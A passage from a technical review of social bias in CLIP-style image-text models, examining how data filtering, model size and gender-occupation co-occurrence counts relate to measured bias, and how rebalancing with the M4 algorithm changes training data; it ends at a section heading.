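At a significance threshold of 0.01, every dataset family except YFCC15M differed from CC12M in bias. No architecture family met the threshold, and neither did parameter count (p = 0.59) or dataset size (p = 0.04), so the choice of dataset was the strongest predictor of bias. The dataset size result conflicts with that of Berg and colleagues, who compared nine CLIP models and found less bias with larger datasets.

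### How much of the 0.608 is due to filtering

The coefficient for DFN measures the gap between DFN and a dataset with rewritten captions, not the effect of a learned filter over no filter. Even unfiltered or lightly filtered web data scores well above that baseline. DFN's lead is 0.25 over DataComp and 0.28 over LAION, less than half of its coefficient. The intervals for DFN and DataComp overlap, and Ghate and colleagues report no direct test of the difference.

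The baseline is also weak. Sarridis and colleagues later analyzed almost every model in OpenCLIP, and CC12M is not on their list of datasets with at least three models. So Ghate and colleagues probably had at most two CC12M models to compare with everything else. CC12M is also hundreds of times smaller than the largest datasets, so a comparison "at equal dataset size" relies on extrapolation.

A better comparison is between datasets from the same source. According to *MobileCLIP2* (Faghri, Vasu and colleagues, 2025), DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are both filtered subsets of the pool of about 12 billion web pairs that CommonPool models draw on. If quality filtering generally increased bias, DataComp should score higher than CommonPool. It scores slightly lower (0.360 against 0.399), and only DFN stands out. Ghate and colleagues attribute this to DFN's use of a neural network where DataComp used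 simpler rules, but DataComp's filtering also relied on a neural network, CLIP. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of that filter, reproduces it by keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity.

The published coefficients also pool the tests about people with tests about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, which make up eight of the 26. A dataset could therefore get a high coefficient partly because its models recognise weapons well. The regression's outcome variable is the signed effect size, so a model that moves from −0.5 to −0.1 on a race test is recorded as an increase of 0.4, even though it has become less biased in absolute terms. This matters in practice because the average effect sizes for race and age were negative when the targets were images and the attributes were text.

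The regression probably also overstates statistical significance. Each model contributes 26 effect sizes, but the regression has no term for the individual model, so it treats results from one model as largely independent. There is still reasonable evidence that datasets differ, since eight large web datasets all scored above CC12M, but the evidence that DFN's filter in particular strengthens social bias is much weaker.

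### Bias and downstream performance

Ghate and colleagues also compared effect sizes with performance on VTAB+, a suite of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. They summarise the correlations as ranging from 0.3 to 0.8 and suggest that developers who optimise for performance may amplify bias. However, most of the strong correlations come from the tests that are not about people.

| Test | Images only | Text only | Image targets, text attributes | Text targets, image attributes |
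|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gender | not reported | −0.27 | −0.51 | not significant |

For race, the correlation was 0.35 with images only, and most of the other results for race and age were not significant. Unsurprisingly, more capable models separate guns from violins more cleanly. The negative gender correlations mean that better models associated men more with pleasantness. Ghate and colleagues suggest this may reinforce gender stereotypes, but since the average model associated women more with pleasantness, the shift could also bring a model closer to neutral.

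### Worst-group accuracy

Sarridis and colleagues measured a different problem, the use of shortcuts, which are features that often accompany the right answer without being part of it. They tested 194 models, spanning 16 families and 24 training datasets, on two collections of images with known shortcuts.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The model classifies each person's hair as blonde or not, and gender is the shortcut because few of the blonde people are men. Hair colour and gender together define four groups. UrbanCars contains artificial scenes, each with a car pasted onto a city or country background beside another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model classifies each car as a city car (sedan, sports car or compact) or a country car (truck, jeep or pickup). The background and the object are both shortcuts, and together with the car type they define eight groups.

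Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst:

$$
\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in G}\frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].
$$

*D*_g is the set of test images in group *g*, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when the model's answer *f(x)* matches the true label *y*. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of blonde women, 92% of other women, 60% of blond men and 97% of other men. If 1% of the photographs show blond men, its overall accuracy is about 94%, but its worst-group accuracy is 60%. With two possible answers, random guessing gives a worst-group accuracy of about 50%, and always giving the same answer gives zero.

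Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by size, amount of training data and score. They used the Spearman correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

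Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but no better at resisting two shortcuts at once. In 11 sets of models that differed only in the size of the image encoder, a larger encoder on average raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered the worst-group score by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars changes were erratic, with 12 increases and 13 decreases. For example, three SigLIP 2 models of increasing size, with the same image resolution, scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%.

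The researchers suggest that larger models get better at exploiting context. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when the background and object both fit the car, but 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Data size had correlations of 0.53 and 0.54 in the same two cases.

The result for data size needs some caution because the 194 models were trained on only 24 datasets, so they are not independent tests of a dataset's effect. Average UrbanCars scores for CommonPool models rose from 21.2% with 13 million pairs to 40.7% with 128 million and 62.0% with about a billion, then fell to 60.8% with 12.8 billion. The smallest datasets produced models that could barely recognise anything, with the 13-million-pair models scoring only 3.8% on ImageNet, so some of the correlation probably reflects whether a model works at all. On CelebA, though, the average still rose from 52.7% to 82.1% between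 the two largest sizes.

### The 25-point gap

Sarridis and colleagues also compare models by the quality of their training data. Models trained on DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, and models trained on what they call the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. They describe the gap of about 25 points as "attributable to curation alone", but the evidence does not support this, for several reasons.

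Faghri and colleagues built DFNDR-2B from the filtered dataset DFN-2B by adding captions from an image-captioning model and embeddings from two existing CLIP models, the "teachers". During training, the new model learns to reproduce the teachers' similarities between images and texts, so it learns from much more than the selected pairs. In their experiments with samples of about 12 million pairs, replacing DataComp with DFN raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.6% to 49.9%, and adding teachers and synthetic captions to DFN raised it to 63.0%. These figures measure recognition and not shortcuts, but they show that the additions change a model more than the filter does. Faghri and colleagues' MobileCLIP2 models also have their own architectures.

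DFN-2B without the additions averaged 62.8% on UrbanCars. The two large CommonPool datasets, which Sarridis and colleagues class as unfiltered, averaged 62.0% and 60.8%. The small difference is only weak evidence that the filter contributed little, because the "unfiltered" label is unreliable. The OpenCLIP discussion page *datasets for pretrained models* lists small CommonPool models with image, text and basic filters alongside one with no filter in its name, so the CommonPool averages may mix filtered and unfiltered data.

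The other side of the 25-point comparison has a more serious problem, because "unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B" is probably filtered. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie et al., 2024) describes a selection of 2.5 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, made with the MetaCLIP method. The method keeps pairs whose text matches one of 500,000 words and phrases, then limits how many pairs each common entry can contribute. The Hugging Face model card for one of the resulting models, *metaclip h14 fullcc2.5b*, describes it as MetaCLIP applied to 2.5 billion data points of Common Crawl. That wording could explain the "unfiltered" label.

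The ImageNet scores also suggest that the label is wrong. The project's README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists 67.6%, 72.1%, 79.2%, 80.5% and 82.1% for five sizes of model trained on this selection. Sarridis and colleagues report 66.2%, 70.4%, 77.9%, 79.5% and 80.9% for the same five sizes trained on "CommonCrawl-2.5B". These scores are one or two points below the README's, as are their scores for the models they label as MetaCLIP. When Xu and colleagues trained the smallest of these architectures on raw English web pairs, it reached only 57.4%. If the label is wrong, the 25-point gap is between two filtered datasets.

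Sarridis and colleagues compared datasets using seven sets of models, where the models in each set had the same family, resolution and patch size. Patch size is the width in pixels of the squares into which these image encoders divide a picture. They conclude that curated and larger datasets tend to do better. The table below gives their scores for base-size CLIP models from a related comparison, in which resolution and length of training may still differ.

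| Training data | UrbanCars, patch 16 | UrbanCars, patch 32 | CelebA, patch 16 | CelebA, patch 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| OpenAI-400M | 51.2% | 29.6% | 72.2% | 75.8% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| "CommonCrawl-2.5B" | 70.8% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 76.4% |

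These results show no consistent benefit from filtering. The ranking of the datasets changes with patch size, and the supposedly unfiltered dataset is near the top on UrbanCars. The data may well matter, though, because results differ widely between datasets, especially on UrbanCars.

Of the two tests, only CelebA involves people, and on it DFNDR-2B's 25-point advantage nearly disappears. DFNDR-2B models averaged 78.0% and CommonCrawl-2.5B models averaged 77.7%. Whatever helps DFNDR-2B models ignore city backgrounds does not seem to help them recognise blond men.

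### Model size, data quantity and data source

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared fewer models but measured social bias more directly. Its six models share the same training loss. Two are the small and large versions of OpenAI's CLIP, both trained on 400 million private image-text pairs. The other four are OpenCLIP models of the same two sizes, trained on either 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs.

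The comparison used 10,954 face portraits from FairFace and 4,934 pictures from PATA, which shows people in scenes such as offices and sports grounds. In the crime test, each model chose between crime-related labels and non-human ones, such as animals. Two other tests used positive and negative adjectives for communion (roughly, warmth) and agency (roughly, assertiveness and competence).

Max Skew here is the relative gap between two groups' rates, unlike the logarithmic MaxSkew used for image search. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the score is (0.12 − 0.08)/0.08 = 0.5. For race, the score is the average over all pairs of groups. The table gives the scores for the crime test, where zero means no disparity.

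| Model and training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP, 400M private | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| Large CLIP, 400M private | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| Small OpenCLIP, 400M LAION | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| Large OpenCLIP, 400M LAION | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| Small OpenCLIP, 2B LAION | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
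| Large OpenCLIP, 2B LAION | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

The larger model had much less gender disparity than the smaller one when trained on OpenAI's data, but much more when trained on 400 million LAION pairs. The larger OpenCLIP models also had more racial disparity in all four comparisons. Since the loss was the same, Al Sahili and colleagues infer, plausibly, that the effect of size depends on the training data. A regression with a single coefficient for model size, like Ghate and colleagues' fixed effect, can therefore miss size effects that run in opposite directions on different datasets.

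The claims about data are less secure. *Data Matters Most* says in its discussion that every bias measure for OpenCLIP worsened when the LAION data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. In the published results, however, 14 of the 24 scores rose and 10 fell across both encoders, both image collections and all six measures. The abstract says that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION improves gender fairness, but the gender scores got worse in 8 of 12 comparisons, and the paper later describes OpenCLIP as more gender-biased.

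Relative gaps are also unstable when a label is rare. The models gave crime labels to only 3% to 13% of the images, so the score can change a lot if one group's rate shifts by a percentage point. Large CLIP had the lowest gender disparity on FairFace but also labelled 13% of the portraits as criminal, more than any other model. Each row comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance. The audit is decent evidence that bias depends on a combination of data and model size, but it does not establish that the data source matters most.

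### Why filtering looks harmful in one study and helpful in another

The two large comparisons conflict mostly because they measured different things. Ghate and colleagues measured whether a model places a group closer to pleasant or unpleasant items. Sarridis and colleagues tested whether a model can still identify a hair colour or a car when other features point to the wrong answer. A model could improve on the second test and still place African Americans closer to unpleasant words.

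Better recognition could produce both results. If filtering removes pairs whose captions do not match their pictures, the model gets a clearer signal about what things look like. It then separates weapons from instruments more cleanly, which raises the pooled effect size, and identifies a blond man's hair more reliably, which raises worst-group accuracy. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.68 with CelebA scores but only 0.27 with UrbanCars scores, so better recognition cannot account for much of the variation in UrbanCars scores.

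Inconsistent labels also make the studies harder to compare. Ghate and colleagues describe CommonPool as filtered, while Sarridis and colleagues describe it as unfiltered. Ghate and colleagues group together DFN versions that perform very differently in the later study, where DFN-5B averaged 86.2% on CelebA and DFN-2B averaged 73.3%, below LAION-2B's 76.0%. There is therefore little evidence that DFN-2B has a benefit that conflicts with Ghate and colleagues' result.

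The filters behind DFN, DataComp, LAION and MetaCLIP were not designed to balance demographics, though they may change which people appear. MetaCLIP balances its data by concept. Xu and colleagues report that 54 million texts in their pool contained the word "photo", and their method sharply reduces the number of texts kept for such common entries. An equal limit on captions containing "man" and "woman" would not control who appears in pictures captioned "engineer". The one exception is the debiased version of WebLI used to train SigLIP 2. Sarridis and colleagues combine this version with ordinary WebLI in their dataset averages.

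Even with perfect labels, comparing released models cannot isolate the effect of a dataset, because developers who choose different data usually also choose different architectures, training lengths and resolutions. A regression can adjust only for recorded differences, and only where the models overlap. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the data and keeping the architecture and training schedule fixed. Training on raw English pairs gave 57.4% accuracy on ImageNet, text matching raised this to 60.8%, and balancing the concepts raised it to 65.5%. They did not measure social bias, but association tests on the same models would have shown how each step affected it.

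Such an experiment would still test quality filtering. To learn whether rebalancing the people in a dataset reduces bias, researchers need to count how often each group appears with each concept in the training data, and then change those frequencies. Neither of the large comparisons includes these counts, and outsiders cannot make them for OpenAI's dataset because it is private.

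## Tracing a model's gender bias to counts in its training data

LAION-400M is public, so outsiders can do the counting that was missing from the comparisons of released models. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in its images, counted how often women and men appear with each of more than 2,000 words, and compared the counts with the gender bias of models trained on the data. LAION distributes its images as links, some of which no longer work, so the researchers used the 376 million image-text pairs they could download in September 2022, about 91% of the original.

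### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues first used YOLO11, an object detector, which drew a box around each person it found. It drew 276.8 million boxes (an appendix gives 267.4 million). On Phase and FACET, two image collections in which annotators had already marked people, the detector found 98% and 95% of them by a lenient standard of overlap. It did slightly better on men in Phase and on women in FACET, so it probably didn't skew the counts much. The researchers then dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels don't reliably match human ones on boxes that small. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

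To label gender, Girrbach and colleagues trained a small classifier on examples that larger models had labelled. Three multimodal models, which answer written questions about images, labelled 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". All three agreed on about 73% of the boxes. The researchers took 25,000 boxes for each label, almost all with unanimous agreement, and used most of them to fine-tune a SigLIP model. The classifier was right on 97.2% of the examples they had held back, but the larger models had agreed on those examples too, so this is its accuracy on fairly clear cases. Accuracy was 95% on Phase, which has human labels, and 90% on FACET, which Girrbach and colleagues attribute to errors in FACET's own labels.

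Labeling race and ethnicity took an extra step. For each of seven categories, they searched the captions for related country names and terms, and sampled a million boxes from the matching images. They kept a box only if all three models' labels matched the category searched for. They kept 33.5% of the boxes from the search for Black people but only 2.7% from the search for Latino people. A classifier trained on these boxes was correct about 87% of the time.

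Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For race and ethnicity, kappa was 0.638 between people and the classifier and 0.654 between one person and another. The classifier therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, though people often disagree. It also confuses East Asian with Southeast Asian people, and it labels White people "unclear" more often than it does other groups, so observers would probably call a larger share of people White than the classifier does.

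### Which groups appear, and with which words

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. More than half the boxes have the label "unclear" for race and ethnicity. About 28% show White people, roughly four times the share that show Black people, the next largest group. Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women, so most captions that mention an occupation accompany pictures of one gender.

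Girrbach and colleagues also ran their classifiers on CC12M, the dataset with edited captions that Ghate and colleagues had used as their low-bias reference. Its mix of people was similar, with somewhat more White people and more images showing both genders. If models trained on CC12M really are less biased, the mix of people is unlikely to be the reason, and the edited captions are a more likely one.

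To look for harmful associations, they retrieved images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief" and "homicide", and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset. Men's share was 57% higher in the crime-related images. Middle Eastern people's share was 206% higher, or about triple, Black people's was 51% higher, and the shares of Latino, South Asian and Southeast Asian people were each 13% to 20% higher. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

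These figures don't show that the captions describe the people pictured as criminals. A caption with the word "homicide" may accompany a photograph of a detective or a victim's relative, and the word list includes "battery", which can also mean the household product. But CLIP's training matches the whole caption with the whole image, so a photograph of a victim's relative can still strengthen the link between that person's group and a crime word.

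The tone of the captions differs too. Among non-neutral captions, 21% of those for images of women were negative, compared with 33% for men and 40% for Middle Eastern people. This fits Ghate and colleagues' finding that the average model places women closer to pleasant items. But the result depends on what counts as negative, since a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions for images of women, partly because it picked up sexual content.

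### From counts to a fitted line

The transfer test measures whether words that mostly accompany pictures of men in the data are also closer to pictures of men in the model. Girrbach and colleagues took the words from two published lists, one of 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and one of 405 words on subjects such as appearance and healthcare. They kept only dictionary words that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 words from the first list and 356 from the second.

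For each category *c*, they found every caption containing the word and kept those whose images showed only women or only men. The data measure is the share of women among these images:

$$
r(c)=\frac{n_F(c)}{n_F(c)+n_M(c)}.
$$

The model measure resembles an association test with a single word. It compares the word's embedding with a set *F* of images of women and a set *M* of images of men, called probe images:

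$$
d(c)=\frac{w(c)-m(c)}{\sigma(c)},
$$

where *w* is the word's average cosine with the images of women, *m* is its average cosine with the images of men, and *σ* is the standard deviation of its cosines with all the probe images. A negative value means that the word is closer to men. They then fitted a straight line that predicts *d* from *r*, and calculated

$$
R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c\left(d(c)-\hat{d}(c)\right)^2}{\sum_c\left(d(c)-\bar{d}\right)^2},
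$$

where *d̂* is the line's prediction and *d̄* is the average over all categories. An R² of 1 means that every category lies on the line. An R² of 0 means that the line predicts no better than the average does.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 4,000 captions contain the word "beekeeper". Of their images, 900 show only women, 2,100 show only men, and the rest show both or neither. Then *r* is 900/3,000, or 0.30. If the word has an average cosine of 0.212 with the probe images of women and 0.220 with those of men, and the standard deviation is 0.020, then *d* is −0.40. If the line fitted to all the categories is *d̂* = 1.8*r* − 1.0, it gives −0.46 for beekeepers, so the model associates them with men slightly less than predicted.

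For the longer list and a base-size CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the real R² was 0.71 with probe images from LAION-400M, 0.57 with computer-generated faces, and 0.64 with the photographs in Phase. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The two lower figures are more reliable because the LAION probes are crops from the model's own training images. Fits were weaker for the shorter list, perhaps because it includes many adjectives that also describe things other than people in captions.

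For Stable Diffusion, Girrbach and colleagues measured the share of women in generated pictures. They prompted two versions for "a picture of a" person in each category, aiming for 100 usable images per category from each version. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which is later and larger than the related dataset the counts come from. Stable Diffusion also uses a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private.

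### How far the fit supports editing the counts

Bias follows the counts so closely across more than 2,000 categories that the counts, or something closely tied to them, probably matter. Changing co-occurrence in image-text pairs is therefore a plausible way to change the bias. The close fit also limits what one can conclude from Ross and colleagues' view that language contributes more bias than vision, since these counts depend on which pictures accompany a word during training.

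Research on objects supports the same conclusion. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M with synthetic images of paired objects. The model was more accurate when the words for the two objects had higher pointwise mutual information in its training captions, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%.

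Girrbach and colleagues write that 60–70% of the models' gender bias "can be linearly explained" by co-occurrence, but this figure is an R², which describes how bias varies from one category to another. If a model moved every category towards men by the same amount, R² would stay the same, although the model would be more biased. So an R² of 0.64 doesn't mean that balancing the counts would remove 64% of the bias.

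The slope of the line also doesn't predict the effect of an edit. In the invented example, an editor could remove 1,200 pictures of male beekeepers to bring the share of women to 50%. The line's prediction would then rise from −0.46 to −0.10. But the slope comes from comparing beekeepers with nurses and sailors, which differ in much more than their counts. Pictures of sailors contain ships and uniforms, and captions about sailors contain other words that tend to go with men. Removing pictures of male beekeepers doesn't remove these other differences between occupations, so the real effect could be much smaller than predicted. It could also be larger if the removed pictures had the most stereotyped backgrounds.

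The counts and the bias may also share a common cause. LAION-400M and most other web datasets reflect the same society, so counts from one could predict the bias of a model trained on another. The Stable Diffusion result suggests this, since counts from LAION-400M predicted Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as CLIP's. A sharper test would check whether counts from a model's own training data predict its bias better than counts from another dataset do. The only direct test is to change the counts and retrain the model, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did.

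Errors in the gender labels may also inflate the fit slightly. If the classifier tends to label unclear pictures of mechanics as "male", it shifts the count toward the stereotype that CLIP has likely learned. The classifier is 95% accurate on Phase, so these errors can't account for most of the relationship. Random labelling errors would weaken the fit.

### Why balanced categories still lean towards men

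The line is only an approximation. In a supplementary analysis, Girrbach and colleagues found that CLIP's bias rises faster than a straight line for the most male-dominated categories. The idealised theory of CLIP's loss predicts a curve like this. If *q* is the share of women among all the single-gender images, the gap in pointwise mutual information between women and men for category *c* is

$$
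\ln\frac{r(c)}{1-r(c)}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.
$$

Lowering the share of women from 50% to 40% moves the gap by 0.41, but lowering it from 15% to 5% moves the gap by 1.21. The same change in percentage points should therefore have the largest effect in the most lopsided categories.

The theory is less accurate for categories with about equal numbers of women and men. It predicts no gap when a category has the same share of women as the dataset, which is a little under half for LAION-400M. But Girrbach and colleagues found that balanced categories tend to be closer to men in CLIP. The probe images could explain part of this. If the pictures of men happened to be plainer portraits that suited any job title, every category would shift towards men.

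Another explanation is that many captions state the person's gender. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared training images for 62 occupations with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts that did not state gender, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer". Gender was stated in 59.5% of the training captions, and more often when that gender was less common in the job. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% for men. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images, but only 10% of those whose captions did not mention gender, and 10% of the engineers the model generated.

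Seshadri and colleagues measured bias amplification as how much further the generated pictures were from an even gender split than the training images were. The apparent amplification shrank as they made the captions more like the prompts.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
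| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Any caption naming the occupation, with the captions also serving as prompts | 0.68 |

The averages leave out occupations whose bias changed direction between the data and the model. Still, the table is strong evidence that the choice of captions to count can matter as much as the model's behavior.

Girrbach and colleagues counted every caption containing a word, including those with phrases like "female engineer". A model could learn to connect that phrase with women and still connect "engineer" alone with men. This would explain why balanced categories lean towards men, although Seshadri and colleagues studied generated images, not CLIP's embeddings. An editor who adds pictures captioned "female engineer" could therefore balance the count without much weakening the link between "engineer" and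 men. Adding pictures of women captioned just "engineer" should work better.

### Indirect co-occurrence

With outside probe images, a linear fit to training-data counts leaves between 36% and 43% of the variation in CLIP's bias unexplained. A curve explains only 1 to 3 percentage points more, so Girrbach and colleagues suspect indirect co-occurrence, which they call second-order transfer and leave to future work. A category would then be linked to a gender through a proxy, as pilots might be through machinery, so balancing the category's own gender counts would not remove the link.

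LAION-400M contains many associations that could produce such links. Girrbach and colleagues had a multimodal model describe each person. They then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an embedding into recurring features, to find the topics most typical of each group. Firearms and the military ranked high for Middle Eastern men, and beauty pageants and pregnancy ranked high for White women. A model could therefore connect Middle Eastern men with crime words partly through pictures of weapons. Individual topics need checking, though, because the method produces some artefacts. For example, it linked Southeast Asian people to the Java programming language because Java is also the name of an Indonesian island.

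In a parallel result for language models, *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that the sentence "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" made models more likely to guess that the person was a woman. Sentences in which the person only walked past such a place, or came near a stereotyped concept in some other way, had 81% as much effect on average. The experiment varied the prompts, not the training data, so it shows that indirect associations can be strong but not how models acquire them.

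Indirect links are only one possible source of the unexplained part. Words with several meanings, captions that state gender, and labelling errors would also add scatter, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### Crime words and race

The counts also predict bias less well within some groups of words. Nearly all of the 59 crime words that Girrbach and colleagues tested leaned towards men in both the data and the model, but the counts were poor at predicting which words leaned most. The same was true of 42 personality traits. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words, but a small sample makes a correlation less certain and doesn't usually lower it. Two other causes seem more likely. First, if nearly all the words lean the same way, there is less variation to predict. Second, they describe a different data measure for these words, the difference between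 how often a word appears in captions for women and for men. That difference is tiny for any rare word, even one used almost entirely for one gender. Someone editing the dataset to weaken the link between men and crime therefore can't tell from this analysis which words to start with.

For race and ethnicity, the transfer test was inconclusive because too few of the social categories appear often enough with people who are not White. If a group is expected to appear in two of a category's 100 usable images, chance could easily make the count zero or four, which would completely change the measured association. For a group expected to appear in 45 of the 100, chance typically changes the count by only about five. The crime-word figures for race avoid much of this problem because they draw on captions for 63 words, but they describe the data, not the models. Girrbach and colleagues recommend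 studying race with rebalanced data in controlled experiments.

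## Training on rebalanced and deduplicated web data

Model bias closely tracks training-data counts, but this correlation does not show how much changing the counts would reduce the bias. To measure that effect, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, some on ordinary web data and some on versions they had rebalanced by perceived gender and occupation. Rebalancing reduced both representation bias and association bias but eliminated neither.

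Developers use deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated images, to save computing power, but it also changes who appears in a dataset. Experiments on LAION-400M suggest that it can make gender bias worse.

### Labelling gender and occupation

The image-text pairs came from the English part of WebLI, which has no labels for gender or occupation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues labelled the pairs by running a classifier on the images and searching the captions for matching words. Each method catches cases that the other misses. The caption "female judge sentencing" supplied labels that the classifier had missed, while the classifier detected a woman doing sport in an archery picture whose caption didn't mention gender.

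Merging the two sets of labels, so that a pair counts as showing a doctor if either the picture or the caption does, would be simpler but can hide a bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show this with eight made-up pairs. With merged labels, four pairs belong to the group and four don't, and two of each four have the occupation. In the image labels alone, two of the four group members have the occupation and none of the others do. In the caption labels alone, none of the three group members have it and three of the five others do. The encoders would therefore learn from two skewed sources even though the merged labels look balanced.

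They therefore kept the labels separate and removed the correlation for every combination, such as gender in the image with occupation in the caption. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions state a person's gender more often when it is unusual for the job, and this approach also helps with that problem. Suppose 100 captions contain "engineer" and their images show 50 women and 50 men. If 30 captions say "woman" and 10 say "man", the remaining 60 captions accompany 20 women and 40 men, so "engineer" without a gender word still appears more often with men. Balancing the gender words in the captions as well as the people in the images closes this gap, as long as the captions and images agree.

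### The M4 algorithm

Their algorithm is called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4. (Moments are statistics such as averages and covariances.) It gives each pair a weight *q*, which serves as the probability of keeping that pair. Let *s*ₖ be 1 if the pair has group label *k*, *y*ᵣ be 1 if it has occupation label *r*, and πₖ be the group's target share. The weights should satisfy

$$
\left|\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\right]\right|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad
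\left|\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r\right]\right|\le\epsilon_D
$$

for every group and occupation, where 𝔼 is the average over the dataset and the two ε values are small tolerances. The left-hand condition keeps each group's share close to its target. Once that holds, the right-hand condition keeps the covariance between group and occupation close to zero. For labels that are either 0 or 1, zero covariance means that the two are independent.

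For the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, with a target of 50% men and every weight equal to 1, the left-hand quantity is 0.20 and the right-hand quantity for engineers is 0.0625. Weights of 1 for women, 0.107 for male engineers and 0.509 for other men bring both quantities to zero. On average, these weights keep 300 women and 300 men, with 15 engineers in each group, which matches the edit worked out by hand.

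Finding the best set of yes-or-no decisions directly is computationally intractable for large datasets. M4 allows fractional weights and solves

$$
\min_q\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[u\,(q-\eta)^2\right]+V\Big(\sum_k \ell^R_k+\sum_{k,r}\ell^D_{k,r}\Big)
\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}[q]=\eta,\ \ 0\le q\le 1.
$$

The number η is the share of the dataset to keep. The first term penalises the squared distance between each pair's weight and η, so M4 tends to reduce many weights slightly rather than a few weights sharply. If the data had no bias, every pair would get the weight η and M4 would drop pairs at random. The factor *u* is a pair's usefulness, such as a quality score, and a high value keeps the pair's weight closer to η.

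The second term penalises bias. Each ℓ is the amount by which one of the conditions exceeds its tolerance, or zero if it doesn't, and *V* sets the size of the penalty. Because violations are penalised rather than forbidden, M4 still produces weights when it can't meet every condition. For example, no set of weights can keep more than 60% of the collection of 1,000 photographs and balance the genders, because the collection has only 300 women.

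The solution for each pair has a simple form:

$$
q=\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \eta-\frac{v\cdot a+\mu}{u}\right)\right).
$$

Here *a* lists how the pair affects each condition, *v* holds a multiplier for each condition, and μ keeps the average weight at η. A picture of a male engineer adds to the surplus of men, both overall and among engineers, so its weight falls. A picture of a female engineer reduces both surpluses, so its weight rises. M4 processes one pair at a time and raises the multipliers of conditions that the data violate, so it doesn't have to hold billions of pairs in memory.

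Alabdulmohsin and colleagues set η to 0.9, the highest value that could still satisfy the conditions. Dropping 10% of the data was enough because most web images have no gender label. In one trial of the algorithm, the target share was 12% each for men and women. The cuts fell mainly on pictures of people, and the number of "adult" labels from an object detector dropped by about 25%. With η at 0.9 and a maximum weight of 1, M4 can raise a pair's chance of being kept by only about a ninth, so it balances the data almost entirely by removing over-represented examples.

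Imbalances in rare occupations can fall within the tolerance, as they can with association bias. In an evenly split dataset, the covariance for the earlier astronaut example would be only 0.00475, so a tolerance of 0.005 would leave that imbalance uncorrected.

### Three datasets and two stages of training

The researchers compared the original data with two rebalanced versions. In the "balanced" version, they equalised the shares of men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation. In the "proxies" version, they also removed the correlation between gender and 42 other concepts, which a language model had suggested as possible links between gender and occupation. These concepts include "briefcase" for managers and "bench" for judges, along with "tools", "car" and "computer".

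Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained every model from random weights, so the text encoders carried over no stereotypes from earlier training. The standard run covered 1 billion image-text pairs and took 1.3 days on 64 of Google's TPU v2 chips. They used two model sizes and two embedding lengths, and repeated each set-up with three random seeds.

The researchers also trained models in two stages. They started some on rebalanced data and switched to the original data after 10% or 90% of training, and did the reverse for others. This tests whether a developer can fix a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little longer on balanced data.

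### Representation bias depends on the last data seen

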